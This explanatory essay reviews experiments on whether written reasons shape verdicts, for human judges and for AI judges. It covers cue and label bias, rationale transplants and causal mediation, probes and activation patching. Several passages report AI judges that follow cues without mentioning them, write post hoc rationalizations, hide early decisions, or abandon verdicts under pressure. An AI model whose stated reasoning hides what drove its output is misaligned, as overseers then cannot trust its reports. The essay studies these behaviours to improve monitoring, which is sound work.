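The bribe added 1.30 years to the average sentence when judges decided at once, but only 0.34 years when they wrote reasons first. Each group had only 20 to 27 judges, though, so the averages are rough. The bribe's effect is clearly distinguishable from zero in the first group and not in the second, but that doesn't establish that the two effects differ. To test that, one has to compare the gaps directly:

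(0.96 − 0.62) − (2.04 − 0.74) = −0.96 years

The standard error of this figure is 0.53, so writing first might plausibly have reduced the bribe's effect by two years or not at all. The result is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. In the 2018 article based on this research, Liu describes the judges who wrote first as significantly less affected by their negative feelings, which is a little too confident given the dissertation's figures.

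A third case tested whether writing makes judges less responsive to everything, including facts that ought to matter. A restaurant worker who was owed three months' wages stole 23,172 yuan. Some judges also read that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. The earlier conviction added about a year to the sentence whether the judges decided at once or wrote their reasons first, as one would hope. But this estimate is no more precise than the one for the bribe, so writing could have reduced the effect by as much as a year without the experiment detecting it.

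### What a pause can do

The judges who waited a minute gave almost the same sentences as those who wrote, so a judge can apparently get most of the benefit by thinking about the case for longer, without writing anything. The instructions encouraged the waiting judges to reread the case and consider it carefully during the minute. They took 284 seconds on average to decide, compared with 322 for the writers and 206 for those who decided at once.

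This does not prove that writing had no effect. Writing might have helped one group by exposing weak arguments, while rereading might have helped the judges who waited by reminding them of the facts. Some of those who waited may also have drafted an argument in their heads. The pause's estimated effect is even less certain than writing's, and the pause barely changed the bribe's effect on convictions, which was 14 percentage points after a pause and 15 without one.

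Liu asked the writers for the legal and factual reasons that could justify each of the two verdicts, whereas a judicial opinion justifies only the verdict reached. Arguing both sides could improve a judge's decision by making the judge less likely to overlook one of them, but the resulting text doesn't show which argument persuaded the judge.

Another of Liu's experiments also suggests that the content of the text may not be what matters. Some judges had to define a difficult, unrelated legal term before deciding a case that set free will against social norms. Of these judges, 27 of 40 sided with free will, compared with 17 of 37 who had no term to define. The result is borderline (p = 0.056), and experiments on this kind of priming have often failed to replicate. But if it holds up, writing about an irrelevant legal term can also change a judge's decision, perhaps by making the judge more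 careful.

Liu's 2018 article also tested the opposite arrangement, in which the judge decides and someone else writes the reasons, as law clerks do for many judges. Delegating the writing reinforced the judges' biases. Losing the time spent writing would explain why delegation doesn't reduce bias, but not why it increases bias. Bias may increase because reading a competent argument for a first impression makes a judge more confident in it.

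*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes a court in Shenzhen that now works in a similar way. The judge makes an initial decision, a language model writes a post hoc rationalization for it, and the judge revises the text. Liu and Li expected this to strengthen the judges' existing beliefs, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence.

### When there is little bias to correct

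A larger study in Sweden, *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues, 2018), found much less benefit from writing. The researchers sent judges a short case about an assault. One witness had recently served two years in prison for weapons offenses, and the judges had to say how far this damaged his credibility. Before answering, some had to write reasons why it would and would not.

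Among professional judges, 35 of the 143 who answered directly (24%) held the conviction against the witness to some degree, as did 20 of the 96 who wrote reasons (21%). Seven of those who answered directly, but none of those who wrote reasons, thought it clearly or strongly damaging. Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that writing reasons had reduced the weight professional judges gave the conviction, which they call weak evidence. For the 372 lay judges, who sit alongside professionals in Swedish courts, the probability was 38%.

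Most of the judges gave the conviction no weight to begin with, so there was little bias for writing to remove. The comparison may also make writing reasons look more effective than it is. Fewer professional judges returned the version that asked for reasons, and the researchers excluded anyone who left the reasons blank. Those who remained may have been unusually patient people who would have answered cautiously without writing reasons.

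In *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four preregistered experiments to test whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from the law when following it leads to an unjust result, as in the motorcycle accident. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) collected about 50,000 decisions on similar conflicts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and people, including judges. Requiring reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'.

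The models may have had less to correct by writing reasons than a human judge would. When told to follow the law, they largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the law. A judge torn between a rule and sympathy for a defendant may change their mind while writing the reasons, but a model that applies whichever standard the prompt names has no such conflict to resolve, so its reasons would only restate that standard.

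### Switching an AI judge's reasoning on

A language model cannot pause silently as the Zhejiang judges did. It does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it must write more text to think longer. The nearest equivalent to a pause is meaningless filler, as long as the reasoning it replaces, which the model writes before its verdict. Without this control, an experiment that switches reasoning on and off cannot separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of the extra computation.

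That limitation applies to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which compared three small Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. The judges chose between pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which answer in each pair is better. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. In the middle row, thinking was off but the prompt included a rubric, a written list of criteria for that kind of task.

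| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Thinking off, with rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Thinking on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Thinking raised accuracy by about 10 points on average and by 19 points on the reasoning tasks, which are mostly mathematics and code. On safety, a rubric helped much more than thinking, which made almost no difference for the two smaller models. Judging safety requires the policy's definition of a proper refusal, and a judge can't work that out by thinking for longer.

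Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether thinking made the largest model more resistant to cues. When they added a sentence saying that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the verdict changed in 13.5% of comparisons with thinking off and 8.2% with it on. They present this as resistance to bias, but much of the difference may arise because thinking makes verdicts more stable in general. Adding a sentence about an assistant who volunteers at an animal shelter changed 10.8% of verdicts with thinking off and 6.2% with it on. Subtracting the shelter sentence's effect, as if it were a placebo, leaves only 2.6 points for the popularity claim without thinking and 2.0 with it. The shelter sentence is an imperfect placebo because it praises the assistant, but the comparison suggests that thinking did little to reduce the specific effect of the popularity claim.

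Thinking does not protect a judge against every cue. On the hard chat questions, when a label attributed an answer to a named model or a human expert, the judge changed 14.3% of its verdicts with thinking off and 16.3% with it on. The difference is small and may be noise.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern on three benchmarks, using Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code. On safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy. In the individual cases they examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to check something, made no difference when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge began to weigh irrelevant considerations.

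These results fit the idea that some verdicts can't be justified in writing. To defend a wrong solution to an equation step by step, a judge has to write a false step, which it may then detect. But it can defend the weaker of two short stories without writing anything false, by praising restraint in one and richness in the other. So we should expect writing the reasons first to constrain a verdict only where the criteria are strict enough to rule some verdicts out. The extra computation could also explain these results, because checking an equation takes more work than recognizing a polite reply.

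*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that more reasoning made little difference to a judge's consistency. For each of 650 questions, judges compared every pair of six answers, once in each order. The researchers counted how often a judge's preference changed when the two answers were swapped, and how many verdicts they would have to change to produce a coherent ranking. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, improved consistency only slightly.

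Having the judge write its criteria once per question and use them for every pair helped more, reducing the two measures of inconsistency by 16.1% and 11.0%. Feng and colleagues think that judges otherwise shift their standards to suit the answers in front of them, and that fixed criteria make this harder. Adding more argument, by having several copies of a model debate the answers, increased inconsistency in three of the four comparisons, by 45% to 158% on the easier answers.

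### Locking the evidence

Tapwal and colleagues had judges record their evidence before scoring anything. They gave 1,000 pairs of summaries to five small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B. In most of the experiments, both summaries in a pair were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither should have been much better than the other. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

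The judges saw each pair under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** one summary carried a label saying that a language model wrote it, and the other a label saying that an older, traditional program did.
- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** credible-looking badges that carried no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge gave a verdict with the swapped labels, then saw the corrected ones and could revise it.

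The researchers combined these conditions with three protocols. In the baseline, the judge chose the better summary and gave a brief explanation. In the second, structured chain-of-thought, the judge was told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, before giving a verdict. The notes were then locked so the judge could not edit them. The judge scored each summary from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and these scores determined the verdict.

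| | Baseline | Named criteria | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Ties with "true" labels | 0% | 8–22% | 83–93% |
| Verdicts revised after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift toward a summary padded with redundant text | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |

Each range covers the five models. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the researchers ran each condition only once. Random sampling of the 1,000 pairs would move a figure of 80% by only two or three points either way, so chance can't explain the difference between 76% and 22%. It is much less certain whether the result would hold for other tasks or more capable models.

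The paper says the second protocol makes the judge reason before deciding, but the printed prompt does not require this. It lists the four criteria, then specifies an output with the verdict first and the explanation second, as the baseline does. If the models followed that format, only the locked-evidence protocol put written reasons before the verdict, so comparing the first two protocols tests the effect of naming criteria. Naming them let the judges recognize ties when there were no labels, but it also made them more susceptible to padding than they were under the baseline, perhaps because "completeness" seemed to justify preferring the longer summary.

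The locked-evidence judges nearly always answered "tie", which was usually the right answer on these pairs. A judge that always answered "tie" would also resist the labels, but it would be useless. The judges with named criteria usually called a tie too when they saw no labels, but most of those ties disappeared once the labels were added, while the locked-evidence judges' ties remained. This is good evidence that the locked-evidence protocol did more than encourage ties. A further test would be whether judges using it can still pick the better summary when one is better.

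The revision rates may not measure how much the judges relied on the labels. Under the baseline protocol, Mistral chose the same summary in each of the 1,000 pairs whether the labels were "true" or swapped. If it had been following the labels, swapping them should have reversed its choices. Yet it revised 76% of its verdicts after the experimenters corrected the labels. Much of this revision may have been a response to the correction itself, since chat models often back down when told they may have made a mistake. If so, locking the evidence made the judges less likely to back down, which is useful but different from making them ignore the labels.

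Tapwal and colleagues also checked whether flipped labels changed the rationales when the verdict stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, they report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the rationales written with and without labels. By their formula, a distance of 0.5 means that two texts have nothing in common, so these rationales would have to be close to opposites, which is hard to believe when both defend the same verdict. The same measure gave a more plausible 0.08 to 0.28 in the padding experiment. The labels may well have changed the rationales, but these figures are not a reliable measure of how much.

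Unlike the other protocols, the locked-evidence protocol adds quotations, numerical scores and extra steps, any of which might explain the improvement. The printed prompt also keeps the labels visible while the judge takes notes, so a label could still slant the evidence before the protocol locks it. An overseer who knows about a label can remove it, so locking is more useful for cues that are part of the answer, such as length or a confident tone.

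### Better verdicts and unspoken influences

If switching on a judge's reasoning makes its verdicts more accurate, something produced before the verdict must have affected it. The size of the gain is a poor measure of how much, because reasoning can spoil verdicts as well as correct them:

change in accuracy = share corrected − share spoiled

On the reasoning tasks, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge gained 19 points, so at least 19% of its verdicts must have changed. The 1.7-billion-parameter version's safety score barely moved, from 71.6% to 71.7%, but that doesn't show that its verdicts stayed the same. Thinking could have changed almost none of them, or it could have corrected up to 28% and made about as many correct ones wrong.

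A gain also doesn't show that the content of the reasons helped, since the extra computation might have helped regardless of what was written. Nor does it show that the reasons include what drove the verdict. In the bribery case, the judges who wrote their reasons first still gave the corrupt official an average of four months more than the honest woman. If that remaining difference is real, some of them were still punishing the official for the bribe, and the improved average doesn't show whether they gave that as a reason. Likewise, the Qwen judge's accuracy doesn't show whether its reasoning cited the majority's preference.

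Reasoning first can make a rationale that omits a cue more accurate, because the judge may have stopped responding to that cue. But any influence that remains may now affect the verdict by shaping the rationale, as the teacher's label did in the blue-sky example. A judge that prefers the longer summary may write about its completeness and never mention length.

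## Does the text of the rationale carry the decision?

With a few lines of code, an experimenter can replace an AI judge's rationale, keep the request and both answers fixed, and have the model continue from the point where it gives its verdict. The model has no record of what it wrote apart from the text itself, so it generally continues as if it had written the substitute. No study of courts has measured how a different opinion would have affected the vote, because nobody can make a human judge believe she wrote reasons that she didn't. An open model also gives a probability for every possible next token, so the experimenter can read the probability of "A" directly instead of running the judge hundreds of times.

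If that probability changes, the rationale has a causal role. To find out whether a cue such as an expert label affects the verdict through the rationale, the experimenter has to vary the label and the rationale separately.

### Dividing a cue's effect between two routes

Take the two explanations of why the sky is blue, and suppose that answer A either carries a physics teacher's label (cue 1) or carries no label (cue 0). Write V(c, R(c′)) for the probability that the judge picks A when it sees cue c and a rationale written under cue c′, and shorten R(0) and R(1) to R₀ and R₁. These are invented averages over many comparisons, with several rationales for each:

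| | Rationale written without the label (R₀) | Rationale written with the label (R₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees no label | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Judge sees the label | 0.55 | 0.70 |

In ordinary use the judge produces only the 0.50 and the 0.70. The experimenter gets the other two numbers by moving a rationale from one condition to the other. Three differences then describe the label's influence:

total effect = V(1, R₁) − V(0, R₀) = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20

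direct effect = V(1, R₀) − V(0, R₀) = 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05

indirect effect = V(0, R₁) − V(0, R₀) = 0.64 − 0.50 = 0.14

An experiment that only adds or swaps labels would measure the total effect of 0.20. Of that, 0.05 is the direct effect, which does not pass through the rationale's text. Reading the rationales, however carefully, cannot reveal this direct effect, and it would remain even if a filter rewrote every rationale to remove the label's influence.

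The indirect effect of 0.14 is the part of the label's effect on the verdict that passes through the rationale's text, whether or not the text mentions a teacher. An overseer who finds a large indirect effect can compare the rationales written with and without the label to look for what the label changed.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.19, which leaves a remainder of 0.01. The remainder arises because replacing R₀ with R₁ adds 0.14 without the label and 0.15 with it. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) calls these the "pure" and "total" indirect effects. *A Generalized Fiducial Framework for Partially Identified Treatment Effects* (2025) uses the second version, which makes the two parts sum exactly to the total. The choice hardly matters here. From a large remainder, the overseer could conclude that the label and the text work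 together, for instance if praise for A's clarity persuades the judge only when it can also see that a teacher wrote A.

An indirect effect of zero could mean that the label left the rationale unchanged, or that the verdict doesn't depend on the rationale at all. Pasting in a rationale that supports the other answer would show which explanation is right. A total effect of zero can also hide two effects that cancel. For example, a label may directly shift the verdict toward A while the rationales, perhaps after training against bias, shift it away from A.

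These definitions come from statistics, and *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) credits them to Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001. They are hard to apply in studies of people. To measure the direct effect of a drug that also changes patients' diets, a researcher would need patients who take the drug but eat exactly as they would have eaten without it. No such patients exist, so researchers must rely on an assumption their data cannot fully check. With an AI judge, an experimenter can create the equivalent case by showing the judge the label beside a rationale that was written without the label.

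In a simpler test, an overseer can paste the same even-handed paragraph into both conditions and check whether the label still shifts the verdict. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls this kind of quantity a controlled direct effect. It measures the label's effect when every rationale is that one paragraph, but not the label's indirect effect through the rationale. The locked-evidence protocol that Tapwal and colleagues tested tries to close the direct route from label to verdict by having the judge score from its notes alone. If the label is hidden during scoring, any influence it still has must have passed through the notes.

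Some rationales no longer make sense when they are moved beside an unlabeled answer. If R₁ says that A's author is a teacher, for example, the judge may react to the mismatch. Zaman and Srivastava, who ran this kind of analysis on exam questions, avoided this problem by using only reasoning that did not mention the hint. Their estimates therefore apply only to such reasoning, which is the kind that worries overseers most.

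### Cutting, corrupting and paraphrasing

Cruder edits can be informative even when no cue is involved. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' step-by-step reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it, and replaced it with meaningless filler. They found signs that larger models often relied on the reasoning less. Researchers still use versions of all four edits. The table shows how to interpret the main ones, along with the transplant.

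| Edit to the rationale | If the verdict changes | If the verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for the verdict | The judge needed the missing text, or the computation that came with it | The judge had enough to decide, but different text might still have swayed it |
| Insert an error and let the judge continue | The judge relied on the altered claim | The judge ignored the claim, or corrected it from the answers |
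| Paraphrase it | The exact wording mattered, or the verdict is unstable | The content was enough, or the text did not matter |
| Transplant one from another run | The text carries something that differed between the runs | Whatever differed did not reach the verdict through the text |

Two tests of how much a model depends on its written reasoning can disagree. Zaman and Srivastava collected cases in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it, then replaced all of its reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. They also trained a model to unlearn one step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. Gemma looked more dependent on its reasoning than the Llama models by the first test and less dependent by the second. Replacing the reasoning with three dots also left the model with less computation, which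 may be why some of the answers changed.

The obvious objection to these edits is that the judge would never have written the altered text. A rationale that calls A clear and then, mid-paragraph, calls it gibberish may confuse the judge, and its behavior may then be poor evidence about its ordinary verdicts. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty, uses this kind of edit, altering one step, deleting everything after it, and having the model continue from there. The paper acknowledges that the edit is unnatural but argues that models increasingly continue from text they did not write, such as a tool's output or another model's notes.

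That is a good reply for an AI judge that works from another judge's notes, because an overseer would fear errors in those notes. It is weaker for a judge that writes its whole rationale itself. For such a judge, a transplant is the better edit, because the same judge wrote every word of the substitute text about the same comparison.

### A transplant between two rubrics

Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, carried out a transplant on an AI judge using internal vectors instead of readable text. They trained the judge to work through a rubric without writing sentences. It produces about 75 vectors in place of the 600 or 700 tokens of assessment an ordinary judge would write, with each vector standing in for roughly eight tokens. Each vector is a list of numbers that blends the representations of up to ten likely tokens, and the judge feeds each one back into itself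 before producing the next.

The researchers took 398 pairs of answers and changed one criterion in each rubric so that it favored a particular answer. For example, one pair answered a question about who created Superman. The original criterion called for a concise reply, which suited a one-sentence answer, and the altered one called for "thorough and enriching details", which suited a longer answer. As a control, they also reworded the original criterion without changing its meaning.

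Yuan and colleagues measured the results in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two verdicts' probabilities. When the judge was given the altered rubric and produced its own vectors, the log-odds moved toward the favored answer by an average of 4.58. A shift of that size would make an evenly split judge choose the favored answer about 99% of the time. The researchers then gave the judge the original rubric but replayed the vectors it had produced under the altered one. The log-odds moved by 2.75, enough to take an evenly split judge to about 94%. Vectors from the reworded rubric had a much smaller effect.

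The total effect is 4.58 and the indirect effect is 2.75, so the sequence of vectors alone could produce about 60% of the shift. The other 1.83 combines the direct effect with the remainder. Some of it must be direct, because the altered rubric moved the judge's preference even before the first vector. Separating the two would require showing the judge the altered rubric with the original vectors.

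A judge should also respond to this change, because a new criterion is an instruction. The large total effect therefore shows only that the judge follows its rubric. The effect of an irrelevant cue, such as a teacher's label, might divide differently between the two routes.

It is also unclear whether the vectors carried assessments, such as "A gives more detail", or the name of the winner. The written evaluations that Yuan and colleagues used for training end with a judgment of which answer is better, so the vectors probably end with something similar. The replayed vectors had little effect at first and more as the sequence went on, which fits both explanations.

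Readable rationales have the same problem. If R₁ ends with "so A is better", a judge that just repeats that sentence will show a large indirect effect, even if nothing else in the rationale affects its verdict. Before the transplant, an experimenter can reduce the problem by deleting every sentence that names a winner. Another option is to measure the verdict probability after each paragraph to see whether it changes before the conclusion appears. Neither fix is perfect, because a paragraph that lists four faults in B strongly implies that A is better.

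Yuan and colleagues also trained a separate model to turn the vectors into readable text. On vectors derived from written evaluations, it recovered almost exactly which criteria those evaluations had marked as met. This could be useful to an overseer, but the judge doesn't use the translation to reach its verdict. Errors in the translation can also be hard to spot. In one example, the translated evaluation was coherent and nearly complete but reversed the assessment of one criterion.

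### Planting a reason

Hao and colleagues planted ordinary, readable sentences that made models drop Einstein from their lists of scientists. They used 50 such list requests and took 100 samples from each of three models in each condition. When the planted sentence gave a milder reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name, the expected item remained in only 7% to 44% of lists. DeepSeek-R1 dropped the item less often for the milder reason than for the hateful one, so the more sensible reason was not always more effective.

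The models treated the sentence differently depending on where it appeared. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues put the same sentence in the user's message, the system prompt and the thinking trace. When it was in the user's message, the model described leaving out the name as the user's wish. The model wrote as though leaving out the name were its own decision only when the sentence was in the trace. This partly answers the complaint about unnatural text, since the models continued from a very strange sentence as if they had written it.

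But the planted text contained an instruction to avoid Einstein as well as a reason for doing so. The experiment therefore shows that a conclusion in the trace affects the output, but not that a reason does. The equivalent edit for an AI judge would be to insert "I must choose B". It would be more informative to insert a false observation with no conclusion attached, such as "A has the science backwards", and leave the judge to draw the conclusion.

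The models cited the milder planted reason more often than the hateful one, which suggests that they omit planted reasons partly because they were trained not to repeat offensive text.

### Giving a judge a verdict it did not reach

Another kind of experiment fixes the verdict and asks for reasons. It can show how easily the reasons change to fit the verdict, but not whether a rationale influenced it. In a version with people, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked subjects to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice, and many explained in detail why they had preferred it. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

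Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on 50 people doing the kind of work that produces training data for language models. They read two AI responses to a request, chose the better one, and then justified their choice on a new page, which normally showed the chosen response again. In four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response instead. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One person had chosen an answer explaining that the "morning star" is the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

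The page had no A or B label and did not show the two responses side by side, so participants had to remember unfamiliar text to spot the swap. Some also seem to have remembered more than they reported, because their justifications fitted the response they had originally chosen. The study shows that people can write sincere reasons for a verdict they never gave, but not that they had no reasons for their original choices.

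Wu then tested fifteen language models as judges. Each chose between two responses and explained why. The experimenter then replied as if it had chosen the other one: "Great, so you preferred Response A." Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the experimenter 99 times out of 100. In the remaining case, it had first called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. After the false statement, it wrote that Response A was focused, clear and relevant.

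Most of these judges had an advantage over the human participants because they could reread their first reply, which was still in the conversation. Wu repeated the test with judges that had given only a choice, with no reasons. Four of the fifteen then accepted significantly more false statements, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly all the false statements. Wu concludes that some models detect the error by matching the statement against their earlier text, without insight into their own preferences.

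The result also suggests that the earlier rationale helped determine what the judge said next. DeepSeek-R1's original choice was in the conversation whether or not its reasons were included, so it could have corrected the experimenter in either case. It nearly always kept to its verdict when the reasons were there, but gave way about half the time when they were missing. A few sentences of any kind about the chosen response might have had the same effect, though, by making the choice harder to overlook.

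Open pressure was far more effective than a calm false statement. When the experimenter correctly described a judge's choice but pushed the judge to reconsider, the median model abandoned its choice in 91.4% of cases. An overseer questioning a judge should therefore avoid suggesting that the verdict was wrong, since the judge's answer may do little more than defend the view the overseer seems to favor.

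Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much a known answer shapes the reasoning that a model writes to reach it. They gave a model a request and a finished answer and had it write the reasoning in between. One of their measures compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

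average over tokens of [H(next token | request, text so far) − H(next token | request, answer, text so far)]

H is entropy, which is higher when many different tokens are plausible. If knowing the answer makes the text much easier to predict, the answer influences the writing.

Peng and colleagues then instructed the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Its reasoning shared fewer words with the answer, but the entropy measure went up, so the text depended more on the answer even though it appeared to depend on it less. They suggest that a model has to keep track of something to avoid mentioning it. These models could see the answer from the start, unlike a judge that has not yet decided. But if a judge has already chosen a winner, telling it to stay neutral until its last sentence may only hide that choice. A rationale that doesn't name the winner until the end is therefore poor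 evidence that the judge was undecided while writing it.

### Reading the verdict in advance

Researchers can look for signs that a judge model has decided early by training a probe, a small program that predicts something about a model from its internal activity. If a probe can predict the verdict before the judge has written its reasons, that may suggest, but does not prove, that the written reasons have no effect on the verdict.

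*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. The first was a probe. The second cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. The third gave the reasoning so far to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether that reasoning showed a final answer yet.

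On fairly easy questions, which mostly tested recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, while the outside reader needed much more of the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1, where the probe and the outside reader gained accuracy at nearly the same rate. The contrast between easy and hard questions was smaller for GPT-OSS. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on the easy questions and up to 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

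The savings show that much of the later text was unnecessary for getting the easy answers right, but that text may still have been able to change the answer. In Hao and colleagues' lists, for example, Einstein normally appeared more than 99% of the time, so anyone could have predicted his inclusion before the model wrote a word. Yet one different sentence in the trace usually removed him. His inclusion was predictable because the model's usual reasoning reliably led to it.

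An early leaning may also depend on the text to affect the verdict. If a teacher's label makes a judge lean toward A, a probe could detect the leaning at the outset and predict the verdict very well, even if the label had no direct effect and changed the verdict only through the text. The judge can also use later text to check its first impression, usually confirming it but occasionally overturning it. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted substantially at some point, so at least some of that text accompanied a real change.

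Altering a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine. A probe could often predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the internal activity along the direction the probe had found, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision.

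This looks like post hoc rationalization because the experimenters know that the cause of the decision lay outside the reasoning, but the altered activity could still have changed the decision by changing what the model wrote. The experimenters could check this with the same test for a direct effect, altering the activity in the same way and pasting in the reasoning from an unaltered run.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, address that question more directly with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. They found that plausible reasoning had almost no influence on the answer in some combinations of model and task. Models trained specifically to reason tended to depend on their text more than larger models without that training. Because the results varied, one model's reliance on its reasoning may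 not carry over to another.

### What activity inside AI judges reveals

*Opening LLM Judges* tested 50 open judges on a benchmark designed so that the more polished answer is the worse one. Their verdicts agreed with people only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on the same judges' internal activity agreed 84.6% of the time. Always picking the shorter answer would have scored about 80%, because the better answer was usually shorter. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, against 50.7% with scrambled labels.

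So these judges held information that pointed to the better answer while they chose the worse one. This doesn't show that they secretly preferred the better answer, because the researchers trained the probes on human preferences, and a probe can pick out information that the judge never uses. The gap also varied by benchmark, nearly vanishing where length was a poor guide to quality. When the judges graded single answers against a rubric, the probes did no better than the judges' own scores.

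The researchers then tested what influences the verdict by copying in activity from a run with the two answers in the opposite order. In a typical judge, the copied activity began to flip the verdict a little over halfway through the network's layers, well before the layer where the researchers could read the verdict directly. Switching off a few components that respond to position reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for components chosen at random. Removing the internal signal for length eliminated the judges' bias toward longer answers.

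These interventions show that the signals can change a verdict, but the paper does not establish whether the judges relied on the human-preference signal to reach their original verdicts.

These results don't measure how much a written rationale contributes to the verdict. "Halfway" means halfway through the layers the model uses to produce a single token, not halfway through a rationale. The paper also reports that 82% of a biased effect is indirect, but the indirect part passes through other components of the network rather than through written sentences, so the figure isn't evidence that rationales carry 82% of a judge's bias.

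### Which sentences matter

Even when a rationale as a whole has a causal role, most of its sentences may not. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found a way to measure the importance of a single step without inserting any foreign text. They stopped a model just before a step of its reasoning, let it continue 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

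advantage = P(original answer | text up to and including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important out of context. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, which had no effect on the answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

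Only 1.8% of the steps in one set of mathematics problems clearly mattered, and other language models were bad at finding them. Du and colleagues trained several models for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each one ranked highest. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of those steps mattered, but in correct solutions only 8% to 16% did. People reading a judge's rationale might do better, since the study tested only models reading mathematics, but an overseer who picks out the sentence that seems decisive is making the same kind of guess.

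The model writes every continuation itself, so this method addresses the objection about unnatural text. Its weakness is that a step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero. For example, a verdict may depend on the point that A left out the product's name. If the judge makes that point again in every continuation, deleting the sentence has no effect.

That weakness complicates a result from Du and colleagues, who gave a small model 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which readers had strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, the share of the model's answers saying so rose from 37% to 95%. The share of responses containing at least one step that mattered was 58% without the suggestion and 15% with it. The suggestion seems to have settled most answers before the reasoning began, but the model may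 instead have written slanted reasoning in every continuation, and that reasoning may have produced the same answer each time. Resampling cannot separate these explanations because the suggestion stays in the prompt, but pasting in reasoning written without the suggestion would separate them.

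## Can training make rationales more trustworthy?

Training an AI judge on its verdicts alone can make its rationales worse, so several groups now reward the rationale as well. Some compare it with the reasons that people, or a stronger model, gave for the same preference. DeCert instead uses other models to check the argument. These methods produce better arguments, and usually better verdicts too. It is harder to tell whether the rationales also describe more accurately what drove the verdicts.

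### Matching the reasons people give

Wang, Liu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, measure rationale consistency, which is roughly the share of people's reasons that a judge also gives. They started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences between two answers. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons and dropped the vague ones. The judge then lists its own five reasons, most important first, before giving its verdict. Another language model pairs the two lists and gives each pair a score s, from 0 for no match to 1 for the same point with the same evidence. Each reason can belong to only one pair, so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several human reasons. For N comparisons,

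rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ (highest total of s over all pairings) / (number of human reasons)

In the comparison of advertisements for "Tips", o3 scores 3/4 and o3-mini scores 0/4.

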